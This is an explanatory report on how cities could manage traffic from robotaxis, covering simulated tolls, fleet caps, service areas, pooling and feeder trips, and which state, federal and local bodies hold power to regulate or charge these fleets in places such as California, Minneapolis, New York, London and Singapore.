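Nguyen and Müsgens (2024), in *Fuel tax loss in a world of electric mobility*, examine incomes more closely for a toll on private cars in greater Berlin. They changed MATSim so that the importance of money depends on income:

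weight of a euro for a person = average weight × average income / that person's income

In the simulation, the toll on each road rises with the average delay there at that time of day. A €1 toll matters twice as much to someone on half the average income, and half as much to someone on twice the average. The tolls reduced total delay by 28%, although people drove only 2% fewer kilometres, because many drivers changed their route or departure time.

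People with lower-middle incomes lost most from the toll once losses were adjusted for how much a given sum matters to people at different incomes. The richest lost almost nothing, and the poorest lost relatively little. The toll looks fair if judged only by who paid it, since the richest tenth of the population paid 17% of the revenue and the poorest tenth 2.5%. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that many people on lower-middle incomes work in the inner city at fixed hours and so can't easily avoid the toll, while the poorest group includes many students and unemployed people, who have more flexible schedules and tend to use public transport. People who live far from the centre paid the most per trip and generally lost the most.

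The toll would raise about €784 million a year, while travellers' combined loss would be €191 million, so a city could more than compensate them. If it returned the money in equal payments to every adult, each tenth of the population would receive €78 million. The poorest tenth would get about €59 million more than it paid, and the richest tenth would get about €55 million less than it paid.

Nguyen and Müsgens also tested a toll together with 10% more road capacity and public transport that costs passengers 20% less. Every income group gained. The poorest gained the most, and the lower-middle groups gained less than the richest. The test doesn't separate the benefit of cheaper transit from the benefit of added road capacity. Better transit also does little for people in outer districts that it doesn't reach, which may be a reason to give them cash or improve their bus service first.

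These results apply only partly to robotaxis. A robotaxi passenger on the outskirts might have to pay the toll for the car's empty return trip as well as for the ride.

### Limits on the number of cars

A cap on fleet size is simple to understand and enforce, but it doesn't limit how far each vehicle drives. In simulations of automated shuttles in two parts of Atlanta, each shuttle generally drove further when fewer shuttles served the same number of riders, according to *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026). A cap therefore reduces traffic mainly by preventing some rides or making passengers share vehicles.

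Mo, Cao and colleagues (2020) come close to testing a cap on fleet size in *Competition between Shared Autonomous Vehicles and Public Transit*. They simulate trips from homes to the railway station in Tampines, a district of Singapore. In one version the fleet size is fixed, and in another the operator can change it every day to increase its profit. Fares and bus services are the same in both.

When the operator was free to expand its fleet, its cars drove further in total and each carried fewer people. The trips were so short that it could earn more by serving two passengers in separate cars than in one. But passengers also waited less, and the time they saved outweighed the higher fares. A cap on fleet size would have prevented both the extra driving and the shorter waits. The model can't show which matters more, because its road speeds come from existing traffic data and don't fall when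 the fleet grows.

In Seattle, increasing the fleet from 2,000 to 8,000 cars shortened waits substantially, raised the number of people per car and improved revenue relative to costs. A larger fleet can attract enough passengers to make sharing easier, so a tight cap on fleet size might make the service less efficient in Seattle.

If a cap leaves too few cars to meet demand, the operator can raise fares, let people wait longer or withdraw from less profitable districts. People with low incomes and people on the outskirts would probably lose the service first. A cap would also affect some better-off people, though. In a version of the Tampines simulation where the bus operator could also cut service, people who switched from the bus to robotaxis had somewhat higher household incomes than those who stayed on the bus (about S$5,130 a month, compared with S$4,760).

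### Limits on where they operate

An automated car causes the most damage per kilometre in dense areas at rush hour, according to TØI (2025), the Norwegian transport research institute. This is an argument for allowing robotaxis on the outskirts but not in the centre, where residents usually have other ways to travel, although operators would probably prefer the centre to the outskirts.

Neither kind of service area has been tested in isolation. In the virtual city described earlier, AMoD ran only in the business district, but the city also banned private cars there, so the loss of access for most income groups may come largely from the ban. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Mobility, Technology and Demand Scenarios in the Chicago Region* (2024) sets different rules inside and outside the business district but allows the fleet to operate in both areas. Outside the district, the vehicles can take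 people to and from transit stops.

If a boundary ruled out the half-price AMoD ride to work in the earlier commuting example, Clara, who has a car, would lose the equivalent of 6.6 minutes per trip. Emma, who has only the bus and AMoD, would lose the equivalent of 12.6 minutes. Less traffic might make the bus faster, but the bus would have to save Emma 12.6 minutes per trip to make up for her loss.

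An outskirts-only service could help Emma shop locally or reach a station. To get to a hospital in the centre, she would have to change vehicles, which is harder for someone who is ill or carrying a child. A centre-only service would be no use to people in outer districts, where simulations generally predict the largest gains. A city could instead allow trips across the boundary and charge for driving in the centre at busy times, so people who need a direct ride could still get one.

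### Pooling, pick-up and parking rules

The Tampines results suggest that an operator won't always encourage pooling, even where it would reduce traffic. Charging per car could help. In the earlier example, Clara rode alone because pooling saved her only $1.93, less than the $2.50 she would pay to avoid the detour. If her 8-kilometre rush-hour trip also carried a congestion charge of $2.88, splitting the charge with another passenger would save her a further $1.44. Her total saving would be $3.37, so she would choose to share. Chicago's ride-hailing tax, which *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* (2022) examines, encourages sharing more directly, by giving shared rides a discount.

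Requiring every passenger to share a ride would be riskier. On the outskirts, where few trips can be matched, passengers would face long waits, long detours or no ride. Some passengers would also go back to driving alone, unless the city charged private cars too.

Having passengers walk to a pick-up point can also cut driving. In the Chicago model, downtown passengers board and get off at street corners, which avoids some of the detours of door-to-door service. *On-Demand Autonomous Vehicles in Berlin* tests a stop-based service in MATSim. One configuration appeared to cause less congestion, pollution and other harm. The study also found that adding AMoD to a dense city slowed private cars so much that their users lost more than the new passengers gained.

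A 200-metre walk takes most people under three minutes, but some older and disabled people can't manage it, and others would find it difficult at night or in bad weather. A city could let these passengers book door-to-door rides without giving up much of the benefit, since most passengers could still walk.

Parking rules can work against the other policies. As the San Francisco simulation showed, a ban on waiting at the kerb can greatly increase empty driving, so it makes sense only where cars can park elsewhere or their operators must pay for driving around. Higher parking prices discourage private cars but hardly affect a robotaxi that leaves after dropping off its passenger, so they could move drivers into robotaxis without reducing the number of cars on the road.

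### When feeder trips add traffic

Robotaxi rides to and from stations could help people who live too far away to walk use trains. Their effect on traffic depends on how those people travelled before. Suppose a robotaxi carries a passenger 2 kilometres to a station and drives another 2 kilometres empty. If the passenger used to drive 12 kilometres to work, the new trip saves 8 kilometres of driving. If the passenger used to walk or take a bus to the station, it adds 4 kilometres. In this example, the service reduces total driving only if more than a third of its passengers used to drive all the way.

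Even then, it moves traffic to the streets around the station. On the day that Mo and colleagues studied, 51,850 passengers entered Tampines station. If 15% of them arrived in the busiest hour and a tenth of those came alone by robotaxi, a car would arrive every 4.6 seconds. If each car stopped for 30 seconds, at least six or seven would be at the kerb at any time. Pooled rides would reduce the number of cars, but Mo and colleagues found that the operator had little reason to provide them on such short trips.

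Most people in Tampines already reach the station on foot or by bus, so robotaxis there mainly add cars. But total traffic fell in the simulation when the bus operator could also change its service. The operator cut long, winding routes and off-peak buses and put more service on short routes to the station. The model counts a bus as 3.5 cars, so, ignoring empty trips, a robotaxi carrying 1.4 people takes up less road per passenger than a bus carrying fewer than five.

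People who lived near the station tended to walk after the cuts, while those further away switched to robotaxis. Passengers gained on average, but the cuts would hurt people who live on a winding route and can neither walk to the station nor afford a robotaxi.

Subsidies for buses restored some of this service and drew passengers from the robotaxis. They also increased traffic in the model and raised passengers' average cost in time and money, because robotaxis were faster and many of the added buses carried few people. This is weak evidence against bus subsidies in general, because the study covers only one kind of short trip and excludes benefits such as fairness to disadvantaged groups, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge. The study gives stronger support for planning both services together and not running a subsidised robotaxi alongside a nearly empty bus.

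Linking AMoD to rail also had mixed results in the prototype cities. TØI recommends starting with shared, scheduled vehicles that serve stops, and allowing exclusive door-to-door rides only where such vehicles are unsuitable.

### Planning charges and transit together

*Regulating Mobility-on-Demand Services* (Dandl et al., 2021) simulates a regulator that sets road tolls, parking prices and the frequency of public transport, and an operator of automated on-demand vehicles that responds by changing its fares and fleet size. Under the study's standard measure of social welfare, the regulator set the highest toll and the lowest public transport frequency allowed. The operator then cut its fleet and raised its fare. People without cars could therefore face less frequent public transport and more expensive robotaxis under a policy that is best on average.

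When Dandl and colleagues assumed that public transport was cheaper to run and better for the environment, the regulator in their model chose more frequent service, a small toll and much higher parking prices. The recommended policy thus depends heavily on these assumptions.

### Paying operators to follow a plan

Even if a city knows which combination of services it wants, a robotaxi company and a transit agency may each do better by departing from it. Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, calculate how much the city would have to pay them to follow the plan:

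payment = company's gain from departing alone + agency's gain from departing alone

Suppose the company would earn $100,000 a day under the plan but $130,000 if it alone changed its fares and routes. The agency could change its timetable to improve its own result by $10,000. The city would have to promise to pay the company $30,000 and the agency $10,000 if they follow the plan.

In a model of Manhattan, social costs (mainly travel time and operating expenses) rose by 6–7% in light traffic and by 34% in heavy traffic when the robotaxi company and the transit agency each pursued their own interests. The payment needed to prevent this was lowest in moderate traffic. On quiet roads, the plan relies on robotaxis for many trips, but the company would rather charge higher fares, and the agency would run more trains than necessary. On crowded roads, the company wants to carry more passengers than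 the plan allows because it doesn't bear the full cost of the congestion, while the agency would run too few trains.

The best possible plan may not be worth the money. In light traffic, the most ambitious plan tested required 4.6 times the payment of a plan about 5% worse than the best possible one. In heavy traffic, it required about 1.5 times the payment.

The model omits several things that would matter in a real city. The amount of other traffic stays fixed, so drivers can't switch to a robotaxi or return to a road that has become less congested. Passengers choose only between AMoD and public transport, and transit vehicles never share a road with cars.

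Paying a company to limit the congestion it causes may also be hard to defend when the city could charge for that congestion instead. On crowded roads, much of the payment compensates the company for rides it gives up. A congestion charge would make those rides less profitable and so should reduce the payment. The city would also need records of the fleet's trips and routes, or at least its total hours and distance on the road, to check that the company had kept to the plan.

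## Who may regulate robotaxi traffic, and which rules exist

A city can impose the charges and caps that researchers have simulated only if it has the legal power to do so. Three separate powers matter: deciding whether driverless vehicles may use public roads, licensing companies to carry paying passengers, and managing streets, kerbs, parking and road charges. In many places, the government that has to deal with the traffic holds only part of the third power.

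| | Approving the vehicle | Licensing the passenger service | Managing streets and charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | State Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | State Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Cities run most streets and kerbs, but state law restricts what they can charge |
| New York City | State, with a city permit for tests | City's Taxi and Limousine Commission | City runs the streets, and a state authority collects the congestion toll |
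| Britain | National government | National government, with local consent | Local authorities, including Transport for London |
| China | National ministries | City governments, under national guidelines | City governments and traffic police |

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants to run a driverless service resembling a taxi needs a national permit, which the government can grant only with the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority. In London, that authority is Transport for London. In 2025 the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

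Chinese cities have more direct control. Under guidelines the Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023, a taxi with no company staff aboard may operate only in designated areas and with the city government's consent. The operator also needs at least one remote safety worker for every three cars. A city can therefore limit where a fleet runs, though a city that wants to attract the industry may be reluctant to do so.

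New York City capped ride-hailing in 2018, when it stopped issuing most new licences for for-hire vehicles, except wheelchair-accessible ones. The city could cap robotaxis the same way if they needed these licences, but the state decides whether cars may operate without a driver. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to expand automated vehicles beyond New York City, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026).

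### Why many American cities can't cap a fleet

California cities license taxis, but the state treats robotaxi companies, as it does Uber and Lyft, as passenger carriers under the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The state constitution bars cities from regulating matters that the Legislature has assigned to the CPUC, so San Francisco could limit the number of taxis on its streets but not the number of Waymo cars. In August 2023, the CPUC approved paid, round-the-clock robotaxi service in San Francisco over the city's objections.

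Other states restrict cities more explicitly. A 2017 Texas law bars local governments from regulating the operation of automated vehicles, including Waymo's fleets in Austin and Dallas. Florida's law also forbids most local taxes and fees on these vehicles, so Miami could not impose a special charge in place of a cap.

State agencies can limit the size of fleets. Nevada's transport regulator capped Waymo's Las Vegas fleet at 1,000 cars. In California, the robotaxi company Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet in August 2023 at the DMV's request, after several crashes. The DMV's concern was safety, however, and neither California agency has set a fleet limit to control congestion.

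A state can act quickly on safety grounds, as a recent case in California shows. On November 11, 2026, the DMV added a ban on freeway driving to Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. In one incident, three of them drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided in that incident. It also paused freeway trips in other states.

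The freeway ban could also affect city traffic, because some rides that would have used a freeway will now take ordinary streets. The cities that manage those streets had no power over the decision.

### San Diego and San Francisco ask for help

Waymo had final approval to start service in San Diego by August 2026 (Aere, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*). On September 14, the city council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). In its resolution, the council called on the Legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom to "restore local control over autonomous vehicle passenger service" and to protect workers whose jobs the technology may affect (KOGO News, *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?*, 2026).

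*San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles* (Giraudet, 2026) describes the vote as a first step. The resolution gave the city no new powers, and Waymo opened there the same month. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials repeated the request in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

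San Francisco has focused on emergencies. Waymo cars stopped in the streets during a power cut in December 2025 and added to traffic jams on July 4, 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary asking for new standards, including proof that the cars can handle large crowds and unusual traffic, according to KQED. In July he backed a bill in Congress by Representative Kevin Mullin. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) calls this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy and image.

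*Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026) describes a bill that would require companies to give emergency crews standard instructions. Officials could reach the companies through a hotline at any hour and issue a "geofence notice" telling robotaxis to avoid an area during an emergency or other safety hazard. San Diego's resolution supports the bill.

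A geofence notice could keep robotaxis away from a fire or a collapsed road, but San Francisco could not use one to keep them out of downtown every weekday at 8 a.m., because ordinary congestion is not an emergency. The bill would therefore not help with the gradual growth in traffic that the simulations predict.

### Minneapolis and the human monitor

Minneapolis tried to regulate robotaxis before any carried passengers there. Its council voted 7–6 on October 1, 2026, to require a licensed human monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. The monitor would need immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would earn at least the minimum wage. The rule was to start in October 2027.

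Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. The council voted 7–5 on October 15 to override the veto, with one member absent, but needed nine votes. Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026) gives the full sequence. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that supporters promised to try again.

The dispute was mainly about jobs and safety. Council members also said that unregulated robotaxis could disrupt traffic and public transport, but the ordinance did not limit fleet size or empty driving. Its supporters wanted to protect ride-hailing drivers. A study by North Star Policy Action, a union-backed research group, estimated that about 12,000 people, most of them immigrants, drive for ride-hailing companies in Minnesota and together earn $209 million a year.

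Opponents of the measure included some of the people who stand to gain most from robotaxis. Jennifer Dunnam, who heads the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota, told a public hearing that the cars could reduce the problem of drivers refusing passengers with guide dogs. Adam Lane, a policy manager at Waymo, called the measure "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles".

The cost of a monitor makes Lane's description plausible. Suppose a monitor costs $16 an hour and a robotaxi completes 25 rides in a 20-hour day. The monitors' pay would add $12.80 to the cost of each ride, which is more than Clara's fare to work at the full taxi rate in the earlier examples. The rule would probably have limited traffic by keeping the fleet small. But each ride would still involve as much empty driving, and pooling would be harder because the monitor would take up a seat.

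It is also unclear whether Minneapolis had the authority to pass the ordinance. State legislators agreed in spring 2026 that Minnesota needed statewide rules but not on what those rules should be, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). Frey wanted the state to take the lead, and his spokesperson called the ordinance "bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us". According to Mill City Hall, a local politics podcast whose hosts include a former council member, a state advisory council has since recommended legalising the vehicles without local regulation.

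### The federal bill

Congress could restrict states and cities further. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would create national rules for automated vehicles. A manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its system doesn't create an unreasonable risk. Once it had done so, states and cities could not prohibit it, "in whole or in part", from selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce.

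As introduced, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would override state laws on automated vehicles less broadly than news reports tend to suggest. It preserves state and local authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance, environmental rules and, most importantly for robotaxi traffic, "congestion management". A rush-hour charge on all cars would therefore probably survive. A fleet cap is less certain to survive, because a company could call it a partial ban while the city called it congestion management, and a court would have to decide.

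The exception for congestion management would not help San Diego much, because it protects only the authority a city already has. San Diego would still need California to let it regulate robotaxis.

The bill's chances are uncertain. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 on February 10, and Representative Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive reports. An industry group that represents Waymo had lobbied for the bill, while unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). In June, Holland & Knight (2026) still saw no clear consensus within the House committee responsible for the bill.

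Two earlier versions also failed. The 2017 bill passed the House unanimously, but its Senate counterpart stalled, partly because cities and safety advocates objected to broad limits on local rules (Eno Center for Transportation, *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*). Some senators wanted to put the new version into the large transportation bill that Congress has to pass periodically. A House committee approved such a bill in May, but its automation provisions focus on heavier commercial vehicles such as trucks (Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*). In mid-November, campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

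### Charges that apply to robotaxis

Cities have found it easier to tax rides than to limit fleets, although they often need the state's permission to tax as well. A 2018 California law allowed San Francisco to tax ride-hailing and robotaxi fares up to a set rate. The city's voters approved the tax at that maximum rate in 2019.

The table shows the main kinds of charge. New York's charges would apply to robotaxis if the city licensed them like ride-hailing cars, and London's would apply unless robotaxis were exempted.

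| Place | What triggers the charge | Amount | Does it count empty driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | A ride that starts in the city | 3.25% of the fare, or 1.5% if pooled | No |
| Manhattan south of 96th Street | A ride that starts, ends or passes through | $2.75, or $0.75 if pooled | No |
| Manhattan south of 60th Street | A ride to, from, within or through the zone | $1.50, in addition to the charge above | No |
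| Central London | Driving in the zone during charging hours | £18 a day from January 2026, with a discount for electric cars | Only whether the car is in the zone that day |
| Singapore | Passing a charging point | Varies by place and time | Yes, at each charging point |

San Francisco's tax on a $20 solo ride is 65 cents, whether the car drove 1 kilometre or 10 to reach the passenger and whether the ride was at 8 a.m. or midnight. In the earlier example of road charges, a rush-hour ride with 4 kilometres of empty driving caused delays costing $2.88, more than four times the tax. The tax raises money and is slightly lower for shared rides, but it gives the operator no reason to cut empty driving.

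London's charge has a different weakness, because an operator that has paid for the day can keep a car cruising in the zone for another hour at no extra charge. A robotaxi that makes 20 rides in the zone can also spread the £18 across them, which adds 90 pence to each ride before any discount, while a private driver pays the whole amount for one or two trips.

Singapore's system comes closest to charging for the delay a vehicle causes, because the charge depends on the road and the time and is the same for empty and full cars. But a car can still drive empty between charging points for free.

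In 2019 New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission ordered large ride-hailing companies to cut the share of time their cars spent without passengers in the busiest part of Manhattan from about 41% to 31%. Uber sued, and that December a state judge struck down the rule as arbitrary. A city that wants a similar limit for robotaxis would need the power to impose it and evidence to justify the number it chooses.

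### What operators have to disclose

Outsiders know how far Waymo's cars drive without passengers because of California's quarterly reports, although companies can claim confidentiality for everything beyond the monthly totals. Operators argue that detailed trip records would show competitors where demand is highest. Such records could also reveal where individual passengers live and work.

Federal rules barely address robotaxi traffic. As of July 2025, they required companies to report some crashes but not other basic measures of their operations, according to *Rep. Mullin Proposes Bill to Help Evaluate Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). The *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*, another of Mullin's bills, would require companies to report the miles they drive on public roads and any unplanned stoppages.

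The SELF DRIVE Act would also require each manufacturer to report its total miles in automated mode and its miles in "revenue service" every quarter. This requirement would end five years after the Secretary of Transportation issues the final rule. The bill doesn't define "revenue service", which could include empty miles between customers. It also doesn't require separate figures for each city, so the reports could not show how much traffic a fleet adds to San Diego.

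Under the federal bill described in Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), local agencies could see the federal crash data but could not demand the same reports themselves. They would also have to keep any confidential business information secret. The bill as introduced does not bar states from collecting mileage data, so California could keep its current mileage reports.

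City-wide totals are too coarse to enforce most limits. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 kilometres in a day, 40% of them empty. Of these, 1,000 kilometres are in the centre at rush hour, and half of that distance is empty. If the city allows at most 45% empty driving in the centre at rush hour, the operator is breaking the rule, but the daily total looks fine. Different rules therefore need different records:

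| Rule | Records the city would need |
|---|---|
| Cap on fleet size | Each vehicle's identity and the hours it is in service |
| Limit on empty driving | Distance with and without passengers, by area and hour |
| Charge for driving in the centre | Each vehicle's position and time inside the zone |
| Discount for pooling | Separate bookings and the distance that passengers shared |

A fleet cap also has to specify whether it counts cars in service or cars registered. If the limit is 500 cars in service at once, a company could own 700 and rotate them while some charge. If the limit is 500 registered cars, the company could keep each one on the road for more hours. To enforce either limit, the city would have to check the company's records, for example against roadside camera footage, and be able to impose fines large enough to deter violations.

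The city does not need passengers' names for any of this. It could ask for totals by district and hour, which protect privacy better than individual routes, and have an auditor check the underlying records. New York publishes records of individual ride-hailing trips with pick-up and drop-off zones instead of exact addresses. In October 2026 the council of St. Paul, next to Minneapolis, asked its planning commission to study data-sharing by robotaxi companies, along with safety and worker protections.

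### The case for and against local rules

Operators and their supporters object to rules that differ from place to place. Torque News complains that a company has to satisfy two regulators in California and then another set of rules in Arizona. Waymo also argues that restrictions delay safer travel. Rogelberg cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found Waymo's cars were involved in crashes at a lower rate than human-driven ones. If so, a rule that keeps robotaxis out could inconvenience disabled passengers and also cause injuries.

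Cities reply that they must deal with blocked streets, slower buses and drivers who lose work, while the state decides how many robotaxis arrive. The Eno Center also notes that fleets have grown without a federal framework, so differing state rules have evidently not stopped the industry. The safety argument also applies more to some local rules than to others. A city that required different braking software would create a real engineering problem for the operator, but a charge for driving downtown at 8 a.m. only requires the company to know where its cars are, which it already does.

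Limits set city by city could still make traffic worse. Los Angeles County contains 88 cities. If each licensed its own robotaxis, a car might take a passenger 10 kilometres into a neighbouring city where it was not allowed to pick anyone up, then drive 10 kilometres back empty. A regional transport agency could avoid this by setting one cap or charge for the whole area, but in California it would first need the Legislature's permission.
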